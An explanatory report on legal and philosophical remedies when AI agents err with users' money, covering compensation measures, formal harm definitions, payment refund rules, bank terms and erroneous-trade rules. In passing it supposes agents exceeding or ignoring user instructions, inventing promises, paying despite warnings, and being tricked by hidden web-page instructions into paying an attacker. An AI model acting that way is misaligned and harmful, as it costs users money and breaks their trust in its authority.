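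In a mailing-list message titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the case a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis of the problem. That criticism is fair, and it would be unwise to treat the case as authority for the promised position in every claim about a false statement. The choice of measure would matter far more if an agent wrongly told a user that a $50,000 investment carried a guaranteed return of 20%. The deployer would owe the missing return if the measure were the promised position, but only what the user lost by not putting the money elsewhere if it were the counterfactual position.

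### Repair as the next best thing

Legal cases show what courts try to restore, but they don't settle why anyone should restore one position instead of another. The dominant philosophical account of private law is corrective justice. *What Do We Remedy?* (Cornell, 2020) summarises it as the view that the law aims to enable rightful relations among people by remedying wrongs.

The legal philosopher John Gardner argued in *What Is Tort Law For?* (2011) that the reasons behind a duty do not disappear when someone breaks it. If a person can no longer do exactly what they owed, those reasons still favour the next best thing, which is usually repair. Gardner called this the continuity thesis. It explains why the duty to repair falls on the person who broke the original duty, and why repair should come quickly.

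In the fund example, the deployer had a duty to leave the user's investment in fund A alone. It can no longer do that, but it can put the user back into A. On Gardner's view, that is better than paying $2,000 and leaving the user in cash, because it serves the reason for the original duty, which was to respect the user's choice of investment.

The argument is less decisive about amounts, because what to restore depends on the reason for leaving A alone. If the reason was that the user had chosen A, the next best thing is 100 units of A. Cash of the same value might do as well if the aim was to protect the user's savings. The reason can also lapse, as when a user held A only to pay for a house last month and has no particular use for the units now.

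In *Theories of Compensation* (1989), the political philosopher Robert Goodin distinguished two kinds of compensation. One replaces the means a person has lost, so that they can pursue the same ends as before. The other leaves them as well off overall by helping them pursue different ends. Goodin argued that the first is better because people have built their lives around particular projects, and an equally pleasant substitute does not give those projects back.

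The distinction hardly matters for most funds, because anyone can use prompt cash to replace lost units of A almost perfectly. But suppose an agent sells a 2% stake that gave a family control of its company, and the buyer refuses to sell it back. Even a generous premium over the market price would not restore the family's control. Or suppose the agent's error ties up a deposit until after the deadline for buying a flat. When the money arrives, the user can only buy a different flat. In cases like these, a deployer should try much harder to return the asset, or to return the money in time, before offering compensation.

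Goodin's argument can also be taken too far. People often change their plans, and many users hold an investment only for the money. For them, insisting on the original units would be expensive and pointless.

### A formula for harm, and the default it needs

Computer scientists have tried to define harm precisely enough for software to use. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compared how well off a person is with how well off they would have been under a chosen default action. For a finite list of possible outcomes, their definition is:

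harm = the sum, over each y′, of P(y′ | a, x, y) × max(0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y))

Here *a* is what the agent did, ā is the default action, *x* is the circumstances, and *y* is the actual outcome. Each y′ is an outcome the default might have produced, and P is its probability given what actually happened. U is how well off the user is, which can be measured in dollars here. The "max" means that an outcome adds to the harm only if the user would have been better off in it than in *y*. A matching formula gives the benefit, and expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in expected U between the action and the default.

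With the user now at $8,000, two plausible defaults give these results:

| Default action | Harm if A is at $110 | Harm if A is at $70 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave fund A alone | $3,000 | $0 |
| Sell A at $100 and hold cash | $2,000 | $2,000 |

The first row shows the counterfactual position for a user who would have kept A. The figures in the second row match the prior balance. Restoring the old balance is therefore the right counterfactual measure for a user who would otherwise have held cash, but not for most other investors.

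The formula also handles uncertainty about what the user would have done. Suppose A is at $70 and the user was equally likely to have left A alone or moved into cash at $100. The harm is half of $0 plus half of $2,000, or $1,000. Offsetting possible gains against possible losses would give only $500, because the user would have been $1,000 worse off had they kept A. A deployer and a user could easily argue over the $500 difference without noticing that they had used different formulas.

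Richens and colleagues gave an example in which Alice puts $80 into the stock market. Her assistant can multiply her position by up to 20, make a clever trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment. An assistant that maximises expected return multiplies by 20, which turns a loss of $100 into one of $2,000. A standard risk-averse assistant never makes the clever trade, and may even cancel the investment, because it tries to reduce market swings that would have happened anyway. An assistant that avoids harm, measured against leaving the investment alone, neither multiplies the position by 20 nor cancels the investment. A repair claim needs the same distinction between losses the agent caused and losses that came from the market.

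Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, start from a default level of wellbeing instead of a default action. On their definition, an action harms a person if two conditions hold:

1. The person ends up below the default level.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one.

They add a third condition for "strict" harm, that the alternative would not in fact have left the person worse off.

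Suppose the default level is the old balance of $10,000. With A at $110, the wrong trade harmed the user, who has $8,000 and would have had $11,000. With A at $70, the trade did no harm if the only alternative was to leave A alone, but it did if selling A for cash also counts as an alternative. If B had risen to $52 while A was at $110, the user would have $10,400, which is $600 less than without the trade. On this definition, the trade would have done no harm, because $10,400 is above the default level.

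That result looks wrong for investments, but a default level makes more sense in other settings. Beckers and colleagues use the example of a man who decides not to give his friend a set of golf clubs. The friend would have been better off with them, but nobody would say he was harmed. The friend might well be harmed if he were a professional golfer's caddy who had received new clubs every season. Withholding a tip harms a waiter in the United States, where tips are an expected part of income, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. A user whose agent fails to find the cheapest flight is like the friend in the first example, unless the deployer sold the agent as a service that always finds it.

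Each group criticised the other's choice. Beckers and colleagues imagined a doctor who follows the guidelines and gives a patient a drug that causes a rare and severe allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the calculated harm is zero, because the doctor did just that. The same would happen if a deployer chose its own faulty trading procedure as the default. Richens and colleagues would answer that the right default in the doctor's case is giving no treatment.

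They also raised a problem with measuring harm against a default level. Suppose Alice steals money from Bob, and Eve takes pity on him and replaces it. Bob is back at his starting level, so the definition implies that Alice did not harm him. A deployer could likewise argue that its agent did no harm whenever a bank refunded the user out of goodwill.

A simple comparison has more trouble when the loss would have happened anyway. Suppose a second faulty agent was about to make the same trade, and stopped only because the first had already made it. Without the first agent's error, the user would be in the same position, so there seems to be no harm. Beckers and colleagues avoid this conclusion by holding fixed the fact that the second agent did not trade. Richens and colleagues avoid it by ignoring the first agent's effect on the second. But they also object that if a definition allows any fact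 to be held fixed, it will classify harmless choices as harmful. In their example, an officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier, but one of two snipers would have shot the soldier no matter what the officer did. If we assume that the sniper who stayed quiet would have stayed quiet in any case, the officer's choice counts as harmful.

Neither paper offers a general rule for choosing the default. Richens and colleagues leave the choice to whoever uses the formula, and Beckers and colleagues accept that reasonable people will disagree. For an agent that handles money, the user's instruction is usually the best evidence of what the default should be, which is another reason to keep the user's exact words. A standing order to hold A supports leaving A alone as the default, and an order to sell A supports holding cash.

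### Which measure to use

Restoring the old balance is easiest to defend for plain payments. If an agent sends $500 to the wrong person, the money would otherwise have stayed in the account, so restoring the balance puts the user where they would have been, apart from interest. Anyone can check the old balance against a bank statement. This remedy is much less suitable for investments. If a deployer only had to restore old balances, it could ignore instructions in a rising market at little cost, because users would have no claim to the growth they missed. In a falling market, it would have to refund losses that users would have suffered anyway.

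Returning the same assets avoids arguments about price and protects the user against delay. It is usually the best remedy when the user would have kept the assets and the deployer can buy them without moving the market. It works badly for a thinly traded token like LOBSTAR, and it is too generous to a user who would have sold before the price rose.

The counterfactual position is the best candidate for the general rule, because it leaves the user neither richer nor poorer for the error. But it is hard to prove what the user would have done. With A at $110, every user will say they would have kept it, and with A at $70, many will say they were about to sell. Instructions and trading habits from before the error are better evidence than anything either side says once it knows the price. Some people will also object that at $70, a deployer that ignored a clear instruction pays nothing. But the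 error cost the user nothing in that case, and whether the deployer deserves a penalty is a separate question from compensation.

Putting the user in the promised position is appropriate when the deployer, or an agent speaking for it, made a definite promise and the user reasonably relied on it. This discourages deployers from letting their agents say whatever wins a customer. But a model can invent a promise that no business would have made, leaving the deployer to pay for a benefit that never existed. Requiring reasonable reliance limits this risk, since a customer told that a flight to Toronto costs $1 should suspect a mistake.

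A deployer can combine these measures. If A has risen to $110, nobody seriously disputes the first $2,000, so the deployer can pay that at once and argue only about the remaining $1,000. The contract should also fix the measure before anything goes wrong. If users could choose after seeing the price, they would take the counterfactual position when A rose and the prior balance when it fell, which would give them free insurance against a falling market, while a deployer with the same choice would always pay the smaller amount.

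## Reversing payments

The cheapest way to repair a wrong payment is to get the money sent back. Whether that is possible depends on whether the user authorised the payment, how the agent paid, whether the recipient still has the money, and whether the deadline for a claim has passed.

Suppose an agent sends $1,000 from a user's account to a stranger. The payment overdraws the account, and the bank charges a $35 fee. With no money left, the user misses a sale on a laptop and later pays $200 more for it. The total loss is $1,235, and the user can rarely recover all of it under the usual refund rules.

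### Whether the user authorised the payment

Bank refund rules mainly protect customers against payments they did not authorise. In the United States, Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, such as debit card payments and transfers through a banking app, but not wire transfers. It defines an unauthorised transfer as one that somebody else starts "without actual authority" and that brings the consumer no benefit (reproduced in BankersOnline's *Part 1005*). The definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave the "access device" to, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) defines an access device as a card, code or other means of access to the account, so a banking password counts.

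The official commentary on the rule applies this exception even to a relative or co-worker who goes beyond what the consumer allowed. A user who gives an agent a banking password is in much the same position. If the agent had permission to pay the electricity bill but sent $1,000 to a stranger instead, the bank can argue that it owes nothing.

Arguing that software is not a "person" may not help the user avoid the exception, because a transfer is unauthorised only if a person other than the consumer started it. If the agent is merely a tool, the consumer may have started the transfer. If the relevant person is the company that runs the agent, the exception fits well.

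The user has a stronger claim if a thief steals the password from the agent's operator and logs in, because the user gave the thief nothing. Regulation E's wording doesn't clearly resolve the case where hidden instructions on a web page trick the agent into paying an attacker. The attacker had no authority, but the agent that made the payment had the user's password.

Under the EU's Second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a payer's right to a refund depends on whether they consented to the transaction. If the payer denies consenting, the bank must prove that they did, and a record that the correct password was used is not necessarily enough. However, a payer who was grossly negligent with their login details can lose the refund, and a bank might argue that typing them into an unlicensed agent was grossly negligent. It is safer to use a licensed payment initiation service, which can start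 payments from the payer's account with their consent. If such a payment is unauthorised, the bank must refund the payer first, and can then recover the money from the service if the service was at fault.

American wire transfers outside Regulation E fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every state has adopted. The customer is bound by an order they authorised under agency law, and usually also by one that passed a commercially reasonable security check. A customer can escape the second rule by proving that the order came neither from someone they had entrusted with payments nor from someone who got access through a source they controlled. A customer whose AI agent holds their login will usually be unable to prove this.

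Under Regulation E, a user who withdraws an agent's access should tell the bank as well as the agent's operator. Once notified, the bank cannot rely on the exception for later transfers, even if the agent still has a working password.

### The payment method and the deadline

Each payment method has its own way back and its own time limit.

| How the agent paid | What the user can do | Main time limit |
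|---|---|---|
| US debit card or consumer bank transfer | Report an unauthorised transfer to the bank | 60 days after the bank sends the statement; two business days to keep the lowest cap on a stolen card or password |
| US credit card | Ask the merchant for a refund, then dispute the charge with the card issuer | 60 days after the first statement for the legal right; card networks often allow about 120 days |
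| US wire transfer | Ask the bank to cancel it | Before the next bank accepts the order; one year to object to an unauthorised wire |
| US consumer's transfer abroad | Cancel it with the company that sent it | 30 minutes, if the recipient has not yet received the money; 180 days to report an error |
| US business payment through the ACH network, which handles payroll and bills | Send a reversal for a duplicate, wrong amount or wrong recipient | Five banking days |
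| EU bank account | Report an unauthorised payment to the bank | Without undue delay, and within 13 months |

The user should tell the bank that the transfer was wrong and ask the bank to correct it. Under CFPB's *§ 1005.11 Procedures for resolving errors*, only asking whether a payment went through, without asserting an error, does not start the formal process.

A wrong account number is harder to fix, because the payment may be fully authorised. Under PSD2, a bank that pays the account number it received has executed the payment correctly. It must still make reasonable efforts to recover the money and, if that fails, give the payer the information needed to sue. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to check whether the recipient's name matches the account number before sending a transfer. If an agent receives a mismatch warning and pays anyway, the user will struggle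 to hold the bank responsible, so a deployer should make its agent stop and ask.

### What each set of rules gives back

If the $1,000 payment was unauthorised and the user reported it in time, Article 73 of PSD2 requires the bank to refund it by the end of the next business day, unless the bank has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and tells the national authority. Where applicable, the bank must also restore the account to the state it would have been in without the payment. The refund's value date, from which the bank calculates interest, must be no later than the date of the original debit.

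That is the counterfactual position, but only for the account. It includes refunding the $35 overdraft charge and any interest the bank took, because neither would have appeared without the payment. It does not cover the laptop. Article 73 leaves further compensation to the law governing the contract with the bank, and that law differs between member states. The payer may also have to bear up to €50 of the loss if the payment involved a lost, stolen or misappropriated card or login.

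A Payment Services Regulation will replace these rules and apply directly in every member state. The European Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed on it in November 2025. Its transition period is well over a year, so national laws based on Article 73 still governed refunds in December 2026.

The user recovers slightly less under Regulation E. When a bank finds an error, the CFPB's commentary requires it to credit any interest due and refund "any fees imposed by the institution", but not fees it would have charged anyway. So the user's bank must return the $35 it charged. Its duty to correct the error doesn't cover the missed sale, or a $35 late fee charged by a landlord because the rent bounced.

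The user may also have to bear part of the $1,000. A consumer whose access device is stolen bears at most $50 if they report the theft within two business days of learning of it, and up to $500 if they report it later. A consumer who does not report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the statement can lose everything taken after that. The bank can hold the consumer liable only if it has given them the required disclosures, according to eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*.

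Speed can matter as much as the amount. The bank normally has 10 business days to investigate. If it needs longer, it usually has to give the consumer provisional credit, an advance of the disputed money, in the meantime. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Under Regulation E* notes that some banks fail to include interest on this credit when the account earns it, as they should. Once a bank finds an error, it has one business day to correct it, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution and Liability Limitations Under Regulations E and Z*. For a user in our example, provisional credit in time for the sale would be worth $200 more than the same refund a month later.

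Article 4A is narrower. For an unauthorised wire, the bank must refund the payment and "pay interest on the refundable amount", which is about $3.30 a month on $1,000 at 4% a year. Article 4A does not itself require the bank to return the $35 fee, though the user could argue that the bank had no contractual right to charge for an overdraft it caused.

It also protects banks against claims for knock-on losses. If a bank carries out a wire late or wrongly, the customer can recover consequential damages only as far as "an express written agreement of the receiving bank" allows. The drafters had in mind *Evra v Swiss Bank* (1982), in which a bank mishandled a $27,000 wire and the customer lost a valuable ship charter. A trial court awarded about $2.1 million, but an appeals court reversed. The drafters reasoned that banks could not keep wires fast and cheap if they risked liability on that scale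 for a small fee.

| Claim | The $1,000 | The $35 fee | The $200 extra for the laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSD2, Article 73 | Yes, sometimes less €50 | Yes, if the user's bank charged it | Only if national law allows it |
| Regulation E | Yes, less any share the user must bear | Yes, if the user's bank charged it because of the error | No |
| Article 4A | Yes, with interest | Not under Article 4A itself | No, without the bank's written agreement |
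| US credit card dispute | Yes | Yes, if the card issuer charged it because of the disputed amount | No |
| Claim against the recipient | Yes, less what the recipient spent in good faith because of it | No | No |

If the user authorised the payment, the methods in the first three rows usually recover nothing. The user then has to seek the money from the recipient or from the deployer whose agent made the mistake.

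### Card payments and chargebacks

A chargeback reverses a card payment through the cardholder's bank and the merchant's bank. The cardholder complains to their bank, which takes the money back from the merchant's bank and gives a reason from the card network's list. The merchant's bank then usually takes the money from the merchant, who can contest the claim with evidence such as the order and proof of delivery. If neither side concedes, the card network decides.

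A chargeback covers up to the price of the purchase. US credit card holders also have a separate right under Regulation Z to dispute billing errors. An issuer that finds an error must credit "any disputed amount and related finance or other charges". That would include interest and a late fee the issuer charged on the disputed $1,000, but not the extra cost of the laptop.

The card networks' chargeback reasons fit agents' mistakes poorly. Suppose a user asks for size 9 shoes and the agent orders size 6. The merchant sent what the agent ordered, so the goods match their description. The purchase isn't clearly fraud either, because the user gave the agent the card. Credit card law also protects the user less than Regulation E on this point, since it treats a purchase as authorised if the person using the card had even apparent authority. A merchant that sees a valid card and a normal order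 has a good argument that the agent had such authority. Signed AP2 records would at least help to show what the user approved.

Card networks have moved faster on letting agents pay than on refunding their mistakes. Mastercard's Agent Pay lets approved agents make card purchases, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. Approval helps show that a known agent made the purchase, but that agent can still buy the wrong item. In November 2026, Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* reported that American Express was the only credit card provider offering protection against incorrect AI purchases. With other cards, a user who allowed the agent to buy has to rely on ordinary dispute reasons.

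Returning the goods is often easier than disputing the payment. Consumers in the EU can generally cancel an online purchase within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, and the seller must refund the price and the standard delivery charge. This right does not cover some things agents commonly buy, such as hotel rooms for particular dates. American law has no equivalent general right, so users there depend on the shop's returns policy.

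### Undoing an error made with someone else's software

Section 10 of the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. That includes an ordinary online checkout, so the section isn't specific to AI agents, although the term can make it look that way. UETA dates from 1999, and every state except New York has adopted it.

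The section lets an individual escape the effect of an error they made when dealing with another person's electronic agent. Suppose someone orders from a shop's automated system and types 100 lamps instead of 10. They can cancel if all of these conditions hold:

- The shop's system "did not provide an opportunity for the prevention or correction of the error", such as a page on which to check the order.
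- On learning of the error, the buyer promptly tells the shop about it and says that they did not intend the order.
- The buyer takes reasonable steps to return the lamps, following any reasonable instructions from the shop.
- The buyer has not used the lamps or received any benefit from them.

The shop can't remove this right in its terms and conditions. But most shops show a confirmation page, and that alone is usually enough to defeat the claim.

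The larger obstacle for users of AI agents is that Section 10 protects an individual who made a mistake with someone else's program. If the user typed "10 lamps" and their own agent ordered 100, the individual made no mistake in dealing with the shop. The user could reasonably argue that because the law treats the agent's acts as theirs, it should treat its errors the same way. But that reads the text very broadly, and under another section of UETA, two programs can form a contract even if no person knew what they were doing. A company can't use the rule at all, because only a human being counts as an individual.

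UETA has a separate rule for parties who agree on a procedure to detect errors. If only one party follows the procedure, and the other would have detected the error by following it too, the party that followed it can avoid the erroneous record. The rule covers changes or errors in transmission, and it also applies to companies. Two businesses whose agents trade could agree that any order above 50 units needs a second confirmation. When neither rule applies, UETA defers to the parties' contract and the general law of mistake.

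### Getting the money back from the recipient

When neither the bank nor the merchant has to pay, the user can claim directly against the person who received the money, even if that person did nothing wrong. The claim is for restitution, so its starting point is what the recipient gained.

The Supreme Court of Canada set out the rules in *BMP Global Distribution v Bank of Nova Scotia* (2009). BMP, a small distributor, deposited a cheque at the Bank of Nova Scotia, and Royal Bank of Canada paid it. Royal Bank then discovered that the signature on the cheque was forged. The Bank of Nova Scotia took back the money still in BMP's account, along with money BMP had moved to related accounts. A trial judge ordered the Bank of Nova Scotia to pay C$777,336 for doing so, but the Supreme Court ruled in the bank's favour.

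The court began from the principle that a person who pays because of a mistake of fact is entitled to the money back. It then listed three situations in which the claim may fail:

1. The payer intended the recipient to have the money in any event, or the law treats them as having intended it.
2. The recipient gave good consideration, for example because the payment settled a debt they were owed.
3. The recipient changed their position in good faith, typically by spending the money on something they would not otherwise have bought.

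None of these helped BMP. The court also held that the money could still be identified after passing through the banks' clearing system, so the bank could follow it into the related accounts.

Change of position matters most in ordinary cases. Suppose the stranger who received the $1,000 honestly believes it is a tax refund and spends $300 on a weekend trip she would not otherwise have taken. She owes $700. If she spent the $300 on rent she had to pay anyway, she still owes the full $1,000, because the payment saved her $300 of her own money. Once she knows or suspects the payment was a mistake, later spending doesn't reduce what she owes, which is the legal reason for telling her early. The stranger who asked Lobstar Wilde for a few hundred dollars and received far more would have had trouble claiming he thought the whole amount was meant for him.

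The second defence can matter when an agent pays a genuine creditor too much or too early. In August 2020, Citibank meant to send interest to the lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but its staff set up the payment wrongly in the bank's software and sent nearly $900 million of its own money. Some lenders refused to return about $500 million because Revlon owed them the principal. A trial judge in New York let them keep it. An appeals court reversed the ruling in 2022 because the debt was not yet due and the lenders had enough warning signs that they should have asked about the payment.

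AI agents also raise the question of who made the mistake, which these cases did not have to answer. Software has no beliefs in the ordinary legal sense, and the user may have known nothing about the payment. A court could look at what the user or deployer believed, for example that the agent would pay only the electricity company. A user could also argue that the agent had no authority to give the money away. But if the agent was instructed to give $1,000 to anyone with a sad story, the first defence is likely to defeat the claim, even if the gift was foolish.

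### The American banks' new terms

In autumn 2026, several large American banks tried to block outside agents from customers' accounts and to make customers responsible for any that gained access. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) describes the first step, in October. Citi does not allow third-party agents to log in to accounts or make transactions on its platforms, although customers can share read-only data with certain providers. Bank of America has limited agents' access while it works out who is liable for payments that AI authorises, and it wants a human to approve money leaving an account. JPMorgan Chase said it would block outside agents until its own protective tools were ready.

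A ban is hard to enforce when the agent uses the customer's own password. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reported in October that major banks were already detecting agents they had not vetted, often ones to which customers had given their login details in breach of the bank's terms.

New terms followed in November in Citibank's *Agreement for Online Funds Transfers* (2026), which covers wires and several other kinds of transfer. The agreement cautions customers against using third-party agents at all. It makes the customer "solely responsible" for an agent's instructions and treats those instructions as authorised "even if they exceed or otherwise conflict with any prompts". The bank also accepts no obligation to investigate whether the agent had authority. If a customer types "never send more than $100" and the agent sends $1,000, the agreement treats the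 full $1,000 as authorised by the customer.

*Banks warn customers* (Mark, 2026), a blog post about the changes, also lists PNC, Citizens and Wells Fargo. According to the post, Citi may also treat a payment as authorised when a thief uses login details that an agent exposed. Under Wells Fargo's terms, effective from November 24, customers use outside agents at their own risk and are told to keep written proof if they revoke an agent's access. Keeping proof is sensible because, under Regulation E, customers remain responsible for someone they gave access to until they notify the bank.

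Banks can fairly object that they see a valid login and a payment order, but not the prompt behind them. If a bank had to refund every payment that a customer blamed on an agent, it would pay for mistakes by software it neither chose nor controls, and some customers would blame an agent for purchases they merely regretted. The deployer is usually better able to prevent and explain the error.

Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. Albu cited an estimate by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Agents could move idle cash into accounts paying between 3.3% and 5%. Paying 3% on the $1.6 trillion would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined annual earnings. This is a reason to be careful about treating a ban on agents purely as consumer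 protection, though it doesn't make the security concerns false.

The main legal objection is that a bank can't contract out of federal consumer law. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which Regulation E implements, invalidates any agreement that waives a consumer's rights under it. Under the Act, the bank has the burden of proving that a transfer was authorised, and it must investigate when a consumer properly reports an error. The official commentary adds that a consumer's carelessness cannot increase their share of the loss. A term that treats every payment an agent makes as authorised, with no duty to investigate, is hard to reconcile with these rules.

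The effect of the new terms therefore depends on the case. If a user gave an agent the password and the agent overspent, Regulation E's exception may already leave the user with the loss, so the new wording adds little. If a thief stole the password from the agent's operator, the wording would remove protection that the statute seems to give, and a court might well refuse to enforce it. Citibank's agreement makes some allowance for statutory protection by sending transfers between its own customers through a separate error procedure and acknowledging that federal law gives consumers additional rights for payments abroad. The wording is likely to have the most effect on domestic wires, because Regulation E doesn't cover them.

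Regulators have not settled the matter. According to Albu, they privately welcomed the October restrictions, and officials thought the law might need to clarify how customers authorise agents and who is liable when something goes wrong. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that federal banking agencies had spent the year leaving AI agents out of their guidance, while state attorneys general wanted Congress to take the opposite approach. By December 7, regulators were reportedly examining whether banks' liability policies for agents were unfair (PYMNTS, *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies*, 2026). Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reported that financial services lawyers expect litigation.

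Until a court or regulator decides, a user who wants an agent to make payments can limit the damage by giving it a separate account with a small balance, as Kiplinger recommends. An agent with access to only $200 can't send $1,000 to a stranger if the account has no overdraft or link to the user's savings.

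## Reversing trades

A mistaken trade is usually harder to reverse than a mistaken payment. Someone who receives $1,000 by accident can return it and be no worse off, provided they haven't spent it. But a person who sells shares to an agent has often already acted on the sale, so cancelling it can shift the loss to them.

Suppose an agent buys 1,000 shares at $50 from a market maker, a firm that makes money by quoting prices to both buyers and sellers. The market maker doesn't want to bet on the share price, so within a second it buys 1,000 replacement shares elsewhere at $49.95, making $50. If the exchange cancels the first trade an hour later, when the price is $48, the market maker is left with 1,000 shares it didn't want and a $1,950 loss from someone else's mistake. If the buyer has already resold the shares, the exchange may have to cancel several more trades.

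Market makers who expect cancellations will also quote worse prices or stop quoting. They are most likely to do this in a falling market, when sellers need them. Exchanges therefore let most mistaken trades stand and cancel only those at plainly wrong prices.

### The American rules on clearly erroneous trades

The current American rules for shares grew out of the crash of May 6, 2010, when prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. A few well-known shares traded for a cent and others for about $100,000. These trades took place at "stub quotes", placeholder prices that market makers had set so far from the market that they expected nobody to accept them. After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, agreed to cancel every trade priced 60% or more away from the 2:40 p.m. price. They cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300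 securities, according to a joint report that September by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the futures regulator.

Many traders told the two regulators that they disliked how the exchanges had chosen the 60% figure. Someone who had sold a $40 share for $16 got it back, while someone who had sold for $17 did not. Buyers during the crash could not know which trades would be canceled, which gave them a reason to stop buying. In June, the Federal Register (2010) published Nasdaq's proposal to replace its "unusual circumstances" provision with a specific one for events involving 20 or more securities. The threshold for such events is now 30%, and traders know it in advance.

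Under Rule 11890, as Nasdaq (2022) amended it, a review of a single trade has four steps:

1. The exchange member that sent the mistaken order files a written complaint within 30 minutes of the trade. Members are brokers and trading firms, so an ordinary user or deployer has to ask their broker to file.
2. Nasdaq finds the reference price, normally the last sale reported on any US market just before the trade.
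3. An official checks whether the trade was far enough from the reference price to meet the threshold.
4. If it was, the official can declare the trade void, generally within 30 minutes of the complaint and always before the market opens the next trading day.

For extreme prices, Nasdaq may accept a complaint up to 60 minutes after the trade. The thresholds depend on the share price and the time of day:

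| Reference price or event | Before 9:30 a.m. and after 4 p.m. | Market hours, for shares without price bands |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 20% | 10% |
| Over $25 and up to $50 | 10% | 5% |
| Over $50 | 6% | 3% |
| 5 to 19 securities within five minutes | 10% | 10% |
| 20 or more securities within five minutes | 30% | 30% |

The second column of percentages now matters much less because most shares have price bands, which are moving limits on the price at which a share can trade. American exchanges introduced them in 2013 in response to the 2010 crash. The limits are 5% above and below the average price over the previous five minutes for most large companies' shares, and 10% for most smaller companies' shares. Some bands widen near the close.

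When the exchanges proposed the price bands, two commenters asked for a presumption that trades inside them would stand, according to a later Federal Register notice. The 2022 amendments have roughly that effect. During market hours, Nasdaq will review a trade in a share with price bands only in unusual cases, such as when the bands were unavailable, a fault at the exchange let the trade through outside them, or the trade took place after a halt. The New York Stock Exchange filed a matching change to its Rule 7.10 the same month, which the SEC (2022) published for comment. FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities* sets similar limits for trades away from the exchanges.

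For example, an agent buys 500 shares of a thinly trading stock at 6:10 p.m. for $46 each, 15% above the last sale price of $40. The evening threshold for a $40 share is 10%, so any purchase at $44 or more qualifies. If the user's broker complains by 6:40 p.m., Nasdaq can void the trade. The user then gives up the shares and gets back $23,000, which is $3,000 more than the shares were worth at the last price. Nasdaq could still let the trade stand if, for instance, the company had just announced good news.

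Now suppose that at 11 a.m. the user tells the agent to buy 500 of the same shares, and it buys 5,000 at $40. The user has spent $180,000 more than they intended, but Nasdaq won't cancel the trade because the price was right. Its rule mentions the number of shares as something an obvious error can affect, but the thresholds only test the price. The trade wouldn't have qualified in the evening either.

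Many of an agent's likely errors are of this second kind. An agent that buys the wrong company's shares or repeats an order will usually do so at the market price. The rules exist to remove false prices from the market, so they do little for a user whose agent ignored an instruction.

Longer trading hours will make the 30-minute deadline harder to meet. In April 2026, the SEC approved Nasdaq's plan to trade for 23 hours a day on weekdays. If an agent makes a mistaken trade at 2 a.m., a user who wakes at seven will have missed the deadline by hours. Rule 11890 will apply to the new Night Session, and the law firm Arnold & Porter noted that the protections against erroneous trades would stay the same. The exchanges have also asked the SEC to approve temporary price bands for overnight trading.

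### Adjusting the price instead of cancelling

Futures are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Real-time market monitoring* section requires American futures exchanges to have the power to adjust or cancel trades when errors or faulty systems disrupt the market. At CME Group, which runs several of the largest, Rule 588 makes adjustment the normal remedy.

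A trader can request a review only by telephoning the exchange's control centre within eight minutes of the trade. Staff then estimate the contract's fair value at the time of the trade. The trade stands if its price was within the contract's "non-reviewable range" around that value. Otherwise, staff move the price to the edge of the range, though they may cancel the trade instead when several parties, prices or contracts are involved. They can also refuse to review a trade, or act on their own initiative to protect the market.

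If an agent buys a 1,000-barrel oil contract at $75 a barrel when the fair value is $70 and the non-reviewable range is $1, staff would change the price to $71. The user would keep the contract but overpay by $1,000 instead of $5,000. If the agent had paid $70.80, the trade would have stood and the user would have lost the whole $800.

Adjusting the price is better than cancelling the sale for a seller who has already hedged. Suppose the seller bought a replacement contract at $70.10 straight after selling at $75, and the market then fell to $67. If staff cancel the sale, the seller holds a contract worth $3,100 less than they paid. If staff adjust the price to $71, the seller has still sold one contract and bought one, and keeps a profit of $900. CME Group's *Trade Cancellations and Price Adjustments on CME Globex* (2009) prefers adjustment because it makes someone who did nothing wrong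 less likely to be left with an open position.

CME's rule also makes the person who entered the mistaken order pay "demonstrated claims of realized losses" from the correction to anyone whose trade the exchange adjusted or cancelled. They don't have to pay for losses that the claimant could reasonably have avoided. The rule doesn't define a realised loss. In ordinary usage, it would include the $3,100 if the seller closed the unwanted contract at $67, but not the profit the seller had hoped to make from selling at $75. If the seller had unreasonably held the contract until the price reached $65, the seller would bear the extra $2,000 loss.

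An older version of the rule was more exact about losses on stop orders, which trigger a trade automatically once the price reaches a chosen level. If a mistaken order triggered a stop order, the loss was the difference between the adjusted price and the market price when the stop order's owner knew, or should have known, what had happened. This is close to the approach suggested earlier for a position an agent opened by mistake, where whoever chose to wait takes any later gain or loss.

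A claimant has five business days to send the exchange a claim, which the exchange forwards to the person who made the error. That person has ten business days to accept or deny the claim, and not responding counts as denying it. After a denial, the claimant can go to arbitration. Until 2009, the person who made the error owed at most $500,000, but CME Group removed this cap because the innocent party's possible loss had no limit.

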